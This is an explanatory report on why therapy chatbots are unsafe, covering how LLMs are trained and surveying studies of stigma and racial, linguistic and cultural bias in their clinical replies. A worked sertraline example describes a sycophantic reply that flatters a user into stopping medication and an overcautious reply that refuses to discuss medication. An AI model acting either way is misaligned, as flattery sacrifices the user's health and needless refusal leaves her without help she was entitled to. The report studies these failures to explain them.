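# Technical obstacles to safe therapy chatbots: bias from training data, hallucination and alignment

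## How therapy chatbots are built and what therapy asks of them

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that people talk to for psychological support or treatment, whether or not its maker intended that use. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text. Further training on conversations turns the model into a chatbot. People use therapy chatbots partly because human care is scarce. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, and that the rest often go without because of cost, stigma or a shortage of services.

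Three technical problems make such use unsafe. LLMs show bias, systematically judging or treating some people differently from others when clinical need does not justify it. They also hallucinate, presenting false or unsupported statements as fact. And developers struggle with alignment, which means making a model's behaviour serve the right goal. In therapy, that goal is the good of the person. All three problems stem from how developers build chatbots.

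### From web text to a chatbot

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and has the model predict each next word from the words before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows more probable next time. Over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, many facts, and the ways people write about one another. The text includes psychiatry textbooks and self-help forums, but also crime novels and jokes about mental patients. The procedure does not separate true sentences from false ones or fair ones from contemptuous ones, because a widespread prejudice helps predict text just as a widespread fact does.

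A model that has only been pretrained is poor at conversation. It may respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means they continue training it, with the same prediction method, on a much smaller set of example conversations that contain the kind of replies they want. Therabot, a research chatbot that Heinz and colleagues tested in a clinical trial, is an LLM fine-tuned on curated mental health dialogues. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped with its work on ChatGPT, some by writing ideal replies to mental health messages and some by rating the replies of different models. OpenAI did not specify whether it used the ideal replies as training examples or as a standard for grading.

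Ratings matter most in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which reply a rater would prefer, then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Raters judge a reply as they read it and cannot see whether the person who received it slept better a month later. Even experts differ over what makes a good reply. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases. Companies also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI has a general document, the Model Spec, and detailed guides to sensitive conversations that describe desired and undesired replies. It uses the guides to train the model and track its performance.

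After training, an operator can still steer the model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. A company can use one to turn a general model into a "CBT coach" in an afternoon. The system prompt doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so whatever the model absorbed in training remains. To give each model the best possible chance in their experiments, Moore and colleagues used a system prompt containing their own summary of what good therapy requires.

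The remaining safeguards are outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that scores each message, for instance on how likely the writer is to be suicidal. When the score passes a threshold, the system may display a helpline number, block a reply or hand the conversation to a different model. Axios, in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), reported that OpenAI had begun to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply and, according to the company, apply safety rules more consistently. Danger can also build up across several conversations that each look harmless. To address this, OpenAI introduced short notes on earlier signs of risk, which it described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes the notes,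 the company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Because a model writes them, the notes can contain errors; in OpenAI's own evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality.

Such a detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of people not at risk whom it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a developer who wants to miss fewer people must accept more false alarms. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI conceded that its classifier had sometimes underestimated the severity of content and that its system had failed to block some content it should have blocked. The company responded by tuning the thresholds.

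When few users are at risk, even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. If 1,500 of a million users are at risk, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It will also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about one flagged person in eight is actually at risk.

### Scripted, general-purpose and purpose-built chatbots

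Therapy chatbots existed before LLMs. In a scripted chatbot, staff write every reply in advance, and the program chooses among them by fixed rules, sometimes with a language-processing component that classifies what the user has typed. Woebot, an app that delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), worked largely this way. A scripted program cannot invent a drug dose, because it can only send replies that staff have written, but it also cannot respond usefully when a user brings up something those staff did not foresee. Moore and colleagues observe that most clinically tested chatbots appear to contain older components of this sort. Good results for those products are therefore weak evidence about chatbots that compose their own sentences.

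People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for everything from tax questions to grief. Companies and research groups design purpose-built chatbots for mental health, many of which consist of a general model with extra fine-tuning, a system prompt and a crisis classifier. These chatbots inherit much of the bias and many of the falsehoods that the general model learned in pretraining. Therabot's researchers screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, ran a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message, which is more protection than a commercial service could easily afford. On some platforms, it is hard to tell general-purpose and purpose-built chatbots apart. Moore and colleagues found a character named "Licensed CBT Therapist" with nearly 20 million chats on Character.ai, a site for conversation with invented personas.

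People mostly choose general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health*, in The Independent, reports on a poll of 2,000 people for the charity Mental Health UK. In the poll, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and 66% of those users had gone to general-purpose platforms rather than to products such as Wysa or Woebot. Most use therefore does not benefit from careful clinical design in the purpose-built products.

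### How many people use them

The most reliable US figures come from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel by random sampling. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. About half (49%) used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five did. Four months later, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of 3,488 adults used chatbots for at least one health-related reason, and 18% of all adults did so to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Asked about people who turn to chatbots for depression, 36% thought chatbots did more to hurt them and 17% thought they did more to help. Adults under 30 were no more hopeful on balance (41% against 23%), even though they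 are the age group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. A George Mason University survey of 507 US adults in December 2025, summarised by Open Minds in *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, put the share at 53.6%. Wording probably explains a good part of the gap, since "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs" covers far more than emotional support. Use also seems to rise with need. In a study of 2,020 University of Bath students, covered by UA.News in *Quarter of Bath students used AI for mental health support*, a quarter had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Only 9.1% of the students invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for students in general.

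In a British Psychological Society poll, 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists reported a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support (reported in Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). That figure depends on what patients tell their therapists, so it would also rise if patients became more open about using AI. Of the practitioners, 87% worried about inaccurate information and 88% about the lack of clinical oversight. In a survey of 2,000 British children aged 11 to 17, 43% had asked AI for advice or emotional support (cited in Clarke, *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice*).

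In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Dataconomy, 2025) put the number at over a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap among the groups.

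These estimates rely on OpenAI's own detection system and definitions, and the company warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved. If the 0.15% were a plain count of flagged users, and the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, about two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI published neither a sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate with the estimate. The system may also undercount, since a search for explicit indicators will miss people who hide what they intend. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude, and it would still be large if the true share were a third of what OpenAI reported.

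### What good therapy requires

Moore and colleagues developed a standard for judging whether a chatbot serves these people well. They drew it from ten documents that train and guide clinicians, including the ethics code of the American Psychological Association, guidelines from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and treatment manuals for bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, suicidal thoughts and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Two of the researchers read all the documents and drafted a list of themes. After revisions to the list, four of them annotated the documents, with two readings of each, and settled every disagreement by discussion. They ended with 17 features of good care.

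The therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client, appears in nine of the ten documents. It includes trust and agreement on goals. Moore and colleagues doubt that software can take part in such a relationship because they think it requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. This objection would apply even if engineers solved every technical problem.

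Seven documents say that therapists should not stigmatise people, meaning hold negative attitudes towards them because they have a mental disorder, and six say that therapists should treat clients equally. Five say that therapists should not collude with delusions. If a client believes that his neighbours are poisoning his water, the therapist does not confirm it, but she may acknowledge how frightened he is and explore how he came to believe it. Six say that therapists should not collude with hallucinations in the clinical sense of hearing or seeing things that are not there, which are unrelated to the hallucinations of an LLM.

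Therapists must also be willing to contradict their clients. Seven documents include guidance on redirecting the client, for example by challenging the client's thinking where appropriate. For crises, eight documents include guidance not to enable suicidal thoughts, and five include hospitalising the client when necessary. A chatbot cannot admit anyone to a hospital, but it can recognise the danger, urge the person to get help and, if its operator has arranged this, alert a human.

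Low counts in this tally do not mean that the guidelines disagree, since a guideline on one condition may not need to cover the symptoms of another. Most of the manuals are variants of CBT because the researchers wanted short, directive texts that would work as system prompts, and other schools of therapy might weigh the list differently. The review also concentrates on acute conditions in which agreeing with the client does harm, so some of these demands would rarely arise for a person with mild work stress.

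Exposure therapy, a standard technique, treats fear by having a person stay with a feared memory or situation until the fear subsides. Someone terrified of contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash for an hour, while the therapist helps her wait for the anxiety to pass. Reassurance at the wrong moment spoils the exercise, because she learns that the reassurance kept her safe.

In cognitive restructuring, a part of CBT, a person examines and revises a distorted thought. A man who concludes from one unanswered message that all his friends despise him might list the evidence for and against, consider other explanations, and arrive at a thought that fits the facts better. The therapist asks questions and lets him reach his own conclusion. This requires a helper who sometimes withholds comfort or agreement, which is difficult for a chatbot trained to favour replies that people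 like on first reading.

### How researchers test a therapy chatbot

Few researchers can test an unproven chatbot on people in crisis, so most evidence comes from substitutes such as vignette studies, in which researchers give a model written cases or messages and rate its replies. Hatch and colleagues collected replies from GPT-4 and human therapists to vignettes about couples therapy, and raters could not reliably tell the two apart. Moore and colleagues note that the raters were members of the general public and that the vignettes seem to have contained no crises. Vignette studies are inexpensive and can be repeated exactly, but many stop after one reply, so they can miss problems that develop slowly, as many in therapy do.

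Researchers can fill part of that gap with a simulated client, a second language model that plays a person in distress and talks with the chatbot over many turns. They can run hundreds of conversations overnight without putting a patient at risk. How well the results apply to real clients depends on how closely the simulated one resembles them, and a model that has learned to be cooperative may be an unusually easy patient.

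Clinicians can't read every conversation that needs scoring, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's replies. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to compare a model fine-tuned on therapy transcripts with unadapted models, without a human baseline. A judge may miss the same problems as the model it scores, particularly if both learned from similar text, so its scores mean little until someone has compared them with clinicians' ratings.

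### One message and three ways to fail

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has taken 100 mg of the antidepressant sertraline every day for a year, feels well, and wants to stop this week. A competent reply would take her wish seriously and ask why she wants to stop. It would explain that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, poor sleep, irritability and sensations like electric shocks, that doctors usually lower the dose in steps over weeks or months, and that she should agree a plan with her prescriber before changing anything. It would also list signs that she needs prompt help, such as returning depression or thoughts of suicide.

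A biased reply may look acceptable until someone compares it with another. She might write in standard English and receive all of the above, while a second woman with the same history sends the same request in African American English and is briskly told to keep taking her tablets, with a remark that patients often stop out of carelessness. Each sentence in the second reply might be defensible by itself, but the difference between the replies is a fault because nothing about the two women's illness or treatment accounts for it. Researchers therefore detect bias by holding the clinical facts constant and varying the person.

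In the hallucinated reply, the chatbot states that sertraline leaves the body within 24 hours, that taking half the dose for three days therefore prevents withdrawal, and that a recent national guideline recommends this schedule. The guideline does not exist, and the pharmacology is wrong. The level of sertraline in the blood takes about a day to fall by half, so some remains for most of a week, and withdrawal symptoms can begin as it falls. The reply would be false for any user, so a pharmacist could refute it without knowing who had asked. A related failure is omission, in which everything the chatbot says is true but it leaves out the warning against stopping suddenly.

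The misaligned reply can be free of both faults. The chatbot congratulates her on taking back control, calls her the best judge of her own body, mentions withdrawal accurately but briefly, and offers to keep her company through the first days without the drug. She would probably rate the reply highly. It puts her wish for approval, and perhaps the company's wish for another conversation, ahead of her health. Agreement or flattery that sacrifices truth or the user's interests is called sycophancy. A chatbot can also be misaligned by being too cautious. If it refuses to discuss medication and gives her a crisis number, it protects its maker from blame but leaves her to stop the drug on her own.

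A real reply can combine these faults. A chatbot that tends to agree with users may invent the three-day schedule because it supports what she already wanted to do. If a developer then connects the chatbot to a reliable drug reference, it may stop giving the false schedule but still encourage her to go ahead.

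## Bias: stigma and unequal treatment learned from text

A difference in treatment is bias when clinical need doesn't justify it. There is a good medical reason for a chatbot to warn a man with bipolar disorder that antidepressants can set off mania, and to leave the warning out for a man without the disorder. Leaving it out for men with bipolar disorder who write in broken English would be bias. A single curt reply is weak evidence of bias because chatbots word their answers differently from run to run, so researchers look for differences that recur over many cases.

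Bias in a therapy chatbot can take four forms. The chatbot may show stigma towards people with certain diagnoses, for instance by advising others to keep away from anyone with schizophrenia. It may give worse care to people of a particular race, sex or class than to others with the same illness. It may perform worse in some languages, or misread people from cultures whose ways of describing distress are rare in its training text. It may also steer everyone towards one school of therapy, whatever their problem.

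The evidence for these biases is uneven. Two studies covering thirteen models both found that LLMs stigmatise some diagnoses, but they used questionnaires and did not observe therapy. Race has been studied the most, but the results conflict on the size of the effect and sometimes on its direction. Only a few studies examine language and culture, and the claim about schools of therapy rests almost entirely on argument.

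### Stigma towards a diagnosis

Pretraining teaches a model what people usually write about an illness, and most of the people who write about schizophrenia do not have it. Newspapers report the rare stabbing by a man with psychosis but not the ordinary lives of others with the same diagnosis. A model that predicts such text well will associate schizophrenia with violence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. Some of these attribute bias to training text that contains stigmatising material and too few severe cases, and suggest that a chatbot may also mirror its user's prejudices. These explanations come from conceptual articles that did not measure the causes they propose.

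Clinicians write some of the stigmatising text themselves. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* examined the notes on psychiatric patients in an emergency department and calculated the ratio of negative sentences for each patient. That ratio was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis, even after the study controlled for sex, race and known risk factors. The result does not prove prejudice, because sicker patients may give clinicians more negative things to record. Hospital notes are also confidential and rarely reach the web, but published case reports draw on them. A model trained on those reports would learn from text that pairs schizophrenia with disapproving language, whatever the reason for the pairing.

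Later training might weaken the association or leave it unchanged. In RLHF, raters may see a reply that advises caution around a man who hears voices as the responsible one, though this is conjecture.

Moore and colleagues measured stigma with questions from the US National Stigma Studies, part of a nationally representative survey. Each question follows a vignette about an invented person. Some of these people meet the criteria for schizophrenia, major depression or alcohol dependence, while the controls have only ordinary daily troubles. The vignettes describe symptoms without naming a diagnosis. In one depression vignette, John has felt down for two weeks, cannot sleep, feels worthless and has withdrawn from his family. In one control vignette, Maria sometimes worries, sleeps badly and argues with relatives, but is otherwise getting along pretty well.

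The researchers used 18 versions of each of the four descriptions, varying gender, race and education, which made 72 vignettes. They asked 14 questions about each vignette, one at a time, for a total of 1,008. They used six of the questions to score stigma. Five were about whether the model was willing to work closely with the person, socialise with them, live next door, be their friend or have them marry into the family, and the sixth was about how likely the person was to be violent. The researchers counted unwillingness or a prediction of violence as stigma.

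The test covered five models: the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the older Llama 2 70B. All ran with the system prompt on good therapy and at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most probable answer.

GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75%. For alcohol dependence, the figures were 43% and 79%. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B showed significantly more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. All five models always answered no to having a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. All but Llama 2 70B gave answers that showed unwillingness to work closely with someone who had alcohol dependence or schizophrenia, and Llama 3.1 405B almost always predicted that the person with schizophrenia would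 be violent. No model showed stigma towards people with daily troubles.

Larger models did not reliably show less stigma. Llama 3.1 405B showed less than the 8B version but significantly more than the 70B version. GPT-4o did not significantly improve on either of the two 70B models tested, one of which was a generation older.

These questions are odd for a language model, which has no family for anyone to marry into and had been told by the system prompt to act as a therapist, who should not befriend clients. Professional distance is unlikely to explain the refusals, though, because the models would then also have refused the people with daily troubles in the control condition. Determining whether the models are harsher than the public would require comparing their answers with people's answers to the same questions.

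Moore and colleagues themselves raise the more serious objection that survey answers are not behaviour. A nurse who would rather not live next door to a man with schizophrenia may still look after him well, and a model that picks "unwilling" may still answer his messages patiently. In humans, reported attitudes match behaviour in some cases. The multiple-choice format adds to the doubt, since smaller models sometimes answer differently in their own words. The researchers also separately tested replies to symptoms such as delusions, which provides an indirect check. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did about equally badly on that test despite very different stigma scores, so a stigma score seems to be a poor guide to at least that kind of failure.

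*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) examined models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, gave an extended version of the survey to eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and had each model write out its reasoning before it answered. They added vignettes on borderline personality disorder, eating disorders, bipolar disorder and psychosis. Two clinical psychologists drew up categories of stigma, such as assumptions that a person is dangerous or incompetent, and clinical experts rated a sample of passages on a five-point scale.

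The reasoning contained much more stigma than the final answers. One model would accept a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that a chronic illness would be grounds for rejecting her. Another would accept a man with everyday worries, but called its willingness "cautious" after noting his emotional struggles and limited education. None of the models described mental illness as hopeless or a moral failing, although the researchers concede that their questions may not have prompted such statements.

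This result supports Moore and colleagues' finding on newer models, with some reservations. Sankar and colleagues counted a passage as stigmatising if it rated "low stigma" or higher, the second point on their scale, so mild remarks raise the totals. A company that sells therapy with human therapists also has an interest in the outcome. Clients do not normally read a model's reasoning, and written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Neither study includes a model released in 2026.

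It is still unclear whether the stigma affects conversations. Sankar and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues, who found that models that appear unbiased on explicit questions still make biased associations when they write freely. If the same applies to mental illness, surveys understate the problem. *SDARE-Bench* (2026) uses two-person and group dialogues, but it tests whether a model can detect stigma and respond to it. A model could do this well and still respond guardedly to a client who has schizophrenia. A direct test would have the same models answer the survey and then talk with simulated clients who differed only in their diagnosis.

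### Different treatment by race, sex and class

Psychiatry already treats groups differently, and its publications pass this pattern on. In a study summarised in *Disparities in Mental Health Care*, Hamilton and colleagues compared patients admitted to an urban hospital that serves people with few other options. Black patients were more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia and less likely to be diagnosed with a mood or anxiety disorder, although population data show that schizophrenia is equally common in the two groups.

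Textbooks also simplify by describing only a typical patient. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the typical patient with anorexia is a thin, White, affluent girl, and that White people make up about 70% of participants in eating disorder research. Men, people from ethnic minorities and poorer people with the illness are easy to miss. In depression, the standard criteria emphasise sadness and hopelessness, but many depressed men show irritability, aggression or heavy drinking.

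A model can exaggerate such a pattern. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans but also affects many people of other races. The model made the patient Black 97% of the time.

McCalla and colleagues suggest that human feedback may add to bias, because raters may prefer replies that match their own stereotypes and RLHF would then reward those stereotypes. They also suggest that training against sexism may overcorrect and hide real differences between men and women. Comparing a model before and after RLHF would test both hypotheses.

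In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) varied only the patient's race in ten cases, two each for schizophrenia, depression, anxiety, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One version of each case left out race, another gave the patient a name associated with Black Americans, and a third used the name and also stated that the patient was Black. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3, each proposed a diagnosis and a treatment plan for each version, which produced 120 outputs. Two psychologists rated the outputs for bias on a scale from 0 to 3, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*.

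The diagnoses barely changed, but the treatment plans often got worse when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* gives examples. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication when an ADHD case stated the patient's race, but otherwise recommended it. Claude suggested guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to make decisions for the patient, in depression cases only when they stated the patient's race. Gemini put more emphasis on reducing alcohol use in anxiety cases that stated the patient's race, although it had the lowest bias scores overall. NewMes-15, the only specialised medical model, had the highest.

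In *Generative AI*, a commentary for psychiatrists, Gershengoren (2025) points out that the researchers collected only one response per condition. This is a serious weakness because a model may mention medication in one run and omit it in the next for the same patient. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference was due to race. The two raters' close agreement does not solve this problem.

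McCalla and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found big shifts in diagnosis. They built 1,152 vignettes about people with eating problems. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and half were ambiguous, with a recent source of stress, weight loss, low appetite and social withdrawal. Each opened with the patient's gender, race, age group, income level, command of English and urban or non-urban home, while the clinical description was supposed to stay the same. In October 2025 and February 2026, they tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had to reply with only a single diagnosis.

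In the clear cases, identity made practically no difference, since the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time. In the ambiguous cases, the diagnoses varied greatly with race and ethnicity:

| Patient described as | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |

The last figure is calculated from the study's other rates; the remaining patients in each row received other diagnoses. The models diagnosed depression about two and a half times as often in Black patients as in White patients. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely to receive this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities.

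Income had a smaller effect. The models diagnosed anorexia in 20.1% of low-income patients and 27.2% of high-income patients, which matches the stereotype that people with anorexia are affluent. Unexpectedly, the models diagnosed both anorexia and depression less often in women than in men. Living in a city made no significant difference to either diagnosis.

The excess of depression diagnoses among Black patients comes entirely from women, in a pattern extreme enough to cast doubt on the headline result for race. The ten models together diagnosed depression in none of 720 ambiguous cases with a White woman, while the published rates imply that roughly nine in ten Black women received the diagnosis. Among men, the models diagnosed depression less often in Black patients than in White ones, with an odds ratio of 0.48. Ten models from five developers are unlikely to share such an extreme pattern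 by chance, especially when they agreed only moderately on ambiguous cases in general. A stereotype common to all of them could explain it, and so could an accidental difference between the clinical texts for different groups. McCalla and colleagues say that a script kept those texts identical, but the size of the effect deserves caution until other researchers check the vignettes, which are published.

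The direction of the effect is also hard to explain from medical records. American clinicians have tended to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients and miss their depression, whereas these models diagnosed depression more often. An association between anorexia and White patients might lead the models to diagnose other patients with depression instead, but it cannot explain why Asian patients received the most diagnoses of anorexia. The researchers suggest that stereotypes about Asian people and thinness may contribute. Their design can show that a model responds to identity, but not what in the training text caused the response.

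The two studies may be more compatible than they look. Bouguettaya and colleagues found stable diagnoses, as McCalla and colleagues did in their clear cases, so identity may matter most when symptoms are ambiguous. Ambiguity would be common in chatbot conversations because users often describe their symptoms incompletely. A chatbot can ask questions, however, whereas McCalla and colleagues made the models commit to one answer, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated the differences.

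Both experiments gave the model the role of a clinician assessing someone else. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) instead tested replies to the person in distress. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers took 11 Reddit posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and rewrote each to make the writer appear to be a Black or White man or woman. Some versions stated this outright, and others hinted at it, for example by mentioning natural hair. Trained classifiers then scored the empathy of the replies.

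GPT-4's average empathy scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 for all groups, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Scores for crowd workers who answered the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54. Changing only the poster's identity had little effect on GPT-4's empathy as the classifiers measured it.

For the study's better-known second result, Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the race of people who had written real posts, then compared its replies. Replies to posts it attributed to Black writers were 2 to 13% less empathetic than replies to writers whose race it could not guess, according to the abstract. In the introduction, the gaps are 2 to 15% for Black writers and 5 to 17% for Asian writers, in a comparison that also includes White writers. The researchers found no such gaps for age or gender.

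However, these were different posts, and their writers may have had different problems. A model may sound warmer about a bereavement than about a dispute with a landlord, whoever is writing. The sample also included only 47 posts that GPT-4 attributed to White writers. The gap could matter to the people who received colder replies, but it is weaker evidence about racial bias than the controlled rewrite, which showed almost none.

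In the stigma survey, Sankar and colleagues also found that the race and gender of the person in the vignette did not affect the answers, and they report that earlier work with the survey found the same. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of race and ethnicity across several uses of LLMs. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 invented patient histories and skewed diagnoses by race, whereas Ito and colleagues found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

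Identity does affect AI medical advice more generally. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* describes a 2025 study in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient profiles. The models sometimes changed their recommendations even though the clinical details were identical. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias, Potential for Misdiagnosis* notes that they were more likely to recommend clinically unnecessary mental health evaluations for some groups. A therapy chatbot with the same tendency might treat ordinary distress as illness in some users but not others.

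These studies make it likely that race can change what an LLM recommends, but they do not show how large the effect is in general, or that every model treats Black users worse in conversation. The evidence on sex is even less consistent. In McCalla and colleagues' experiment, most models diagnosed anorexia more often in men, but the cheaper Llama and Mistral models did so more often in women. None of the mental health studies above tested a model released in 2026.

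### Weaker performance in some languages and cultures

English dominates the text on the web, and much of the psychiatric literature describes patients in North America and Europe. A chatbot trained on this text may recognize depression in a man who says that he feels worthless but miss it in an equally depressed widow who complains of heat in her chest and never mentions sadness. A chatbot that has learned mostly from American self-help may also give unsuitable advice, such as telling a young woman to set firm limits with her parents when she lives in their house and depends on them for money. If a company also recruits most of its raters in English-speaking countries, RLHF will improve the chatbot least in the languages that already have the least text.

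This account is plausible, but few researchers have tested it in therapy. Moore and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Aleem and colleagues found that ChatGPT showed poor multicultural awareness in a therapeutic setting. Iftikhar and colleagues compared LLM-based conversations with peer counselling, in which people without a therapist's training support one another. The LLMs followed CBT guidelines more closely but showed less empathy and cultural understanding. Neither result shows which cultures the models serve worst.

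*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the language of a prompt affects how LLMs evaluate mental health. The researchers gave LLMs established questionnaires in different languages and compared the answers. The questionnaires cover the attitudes of the general public and of health care providers, as well as the shame that people with mental illness direct at themselves. They include a scale specific to depression and vignettes from the same research tradition that Moore and colleagues used.

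A model's results on such a test may differ between languages because it learned harsher attitudes from the text in one language, or because a translated question sounds harsher. As with other survey answers, a model's score on a questionnaire does not show how well it would support someone in that language. To assess that, researchers would need clinicians who are native speakers to judge whole conversations.

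Chatbots may also treat people differently for using a non-standard form of English. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites evidence of covert bias against speakers of African American English. Such bias is harder to detect than open hostility because a model can avoid offensive statements about a group and still respond differently to its dialect. This evidence makes the example of the two women who want to stop sertraline plausible, but it does not come from therapy.

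In McCalla and colleagues' vignettes, the models were somewhat less likely to diagnose anorexia (odds ratio 0.82) and somewhat more likely to diagnose depression (1.22) when the description said that a patient spoke limited English. The description was in fluent English, so the result concerns assumptions about such patients. A patient's own halting messages might have a larger effect or none.

In the same experiment, the ten models agreed less with one another on ambiguous cases when the patient was Asian than when the patient was White. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.127 for Asian patients and 0.412 for White patients. McCalla and colleagues think that Asian patients may be scarce in the training text, or that the text may describe them inconsistently. If so, the advice an Asian user gets may depend heavily on which chatbot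 they use.

### A tilt towards some schools of therapy

CBT is unusually easy to write down because its sessions follow steps, its exercises fit on worksheets, and its manuals list the questions to ask. Psychodynamic therapy, which explores how earlier relationships shape present ones, depends more on what develops between two people over many confidential sessions. Public training text therefore probably contains far more instructions for CBT. If a user asks for help without naming a type of therapy, a model trained on that text may suggest a thought record, the worksheet on which a person lists the evidence for and against a belief.

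Later choices could strengthen the tilt towards CBT. A company that wants a quick system prompt would probably draw on CBT manuals, as Moore and colleagues mostly did. Both psychologists who judged replies for Gabriel and colleagues specialised in CBT, among other things, and a company that recruited only such raters might train its chatbot to favour replies that resemble CBT.

None of this shows that chatbots favour CBT when nobody has asked for it. Iftikhar and colleagues' finding that LLMs follow CBT guidelines closely could reflect a preference for CBT, but a model can follow a method well without preferring it. One of Gabriel and colleagues' psychologists found GPT-4's replies too direct, and the researchers noticed that the model often acted as an adviser. That may reflect a general tendency to give advice, which RLHF could encourage because advice looks helpful on first reading.

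A therapist may have good clinical reasons to choose CBT for panic attacks or obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a preference for it would not always count as bias. The preference becomes a bias when it overrides what the person needs, as when a man whose wife died last month receives a worksheet for correcting distorted thoughts. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give models a range of problems without naming a therapy, then ask clinicians from several schools of therapy to identify the approach in each reply and judge whether it suits the case.

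## Why bias is hard to remove and what research could change that

Good therapy adapts to a person's culture and circumstances, so making a therapy chatbot answer everyone alike to remove bias would make some replies worse. *Challenges of Large Language Models for Mental Health Counseling* (Chung, Dyer and Brocki, 2023) calls culturally and socially relevant support a vital aspect of therapy. A developer therefore has to decide which differences between replies are wrong before trying to remove any.

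### When a different reply is the fair one

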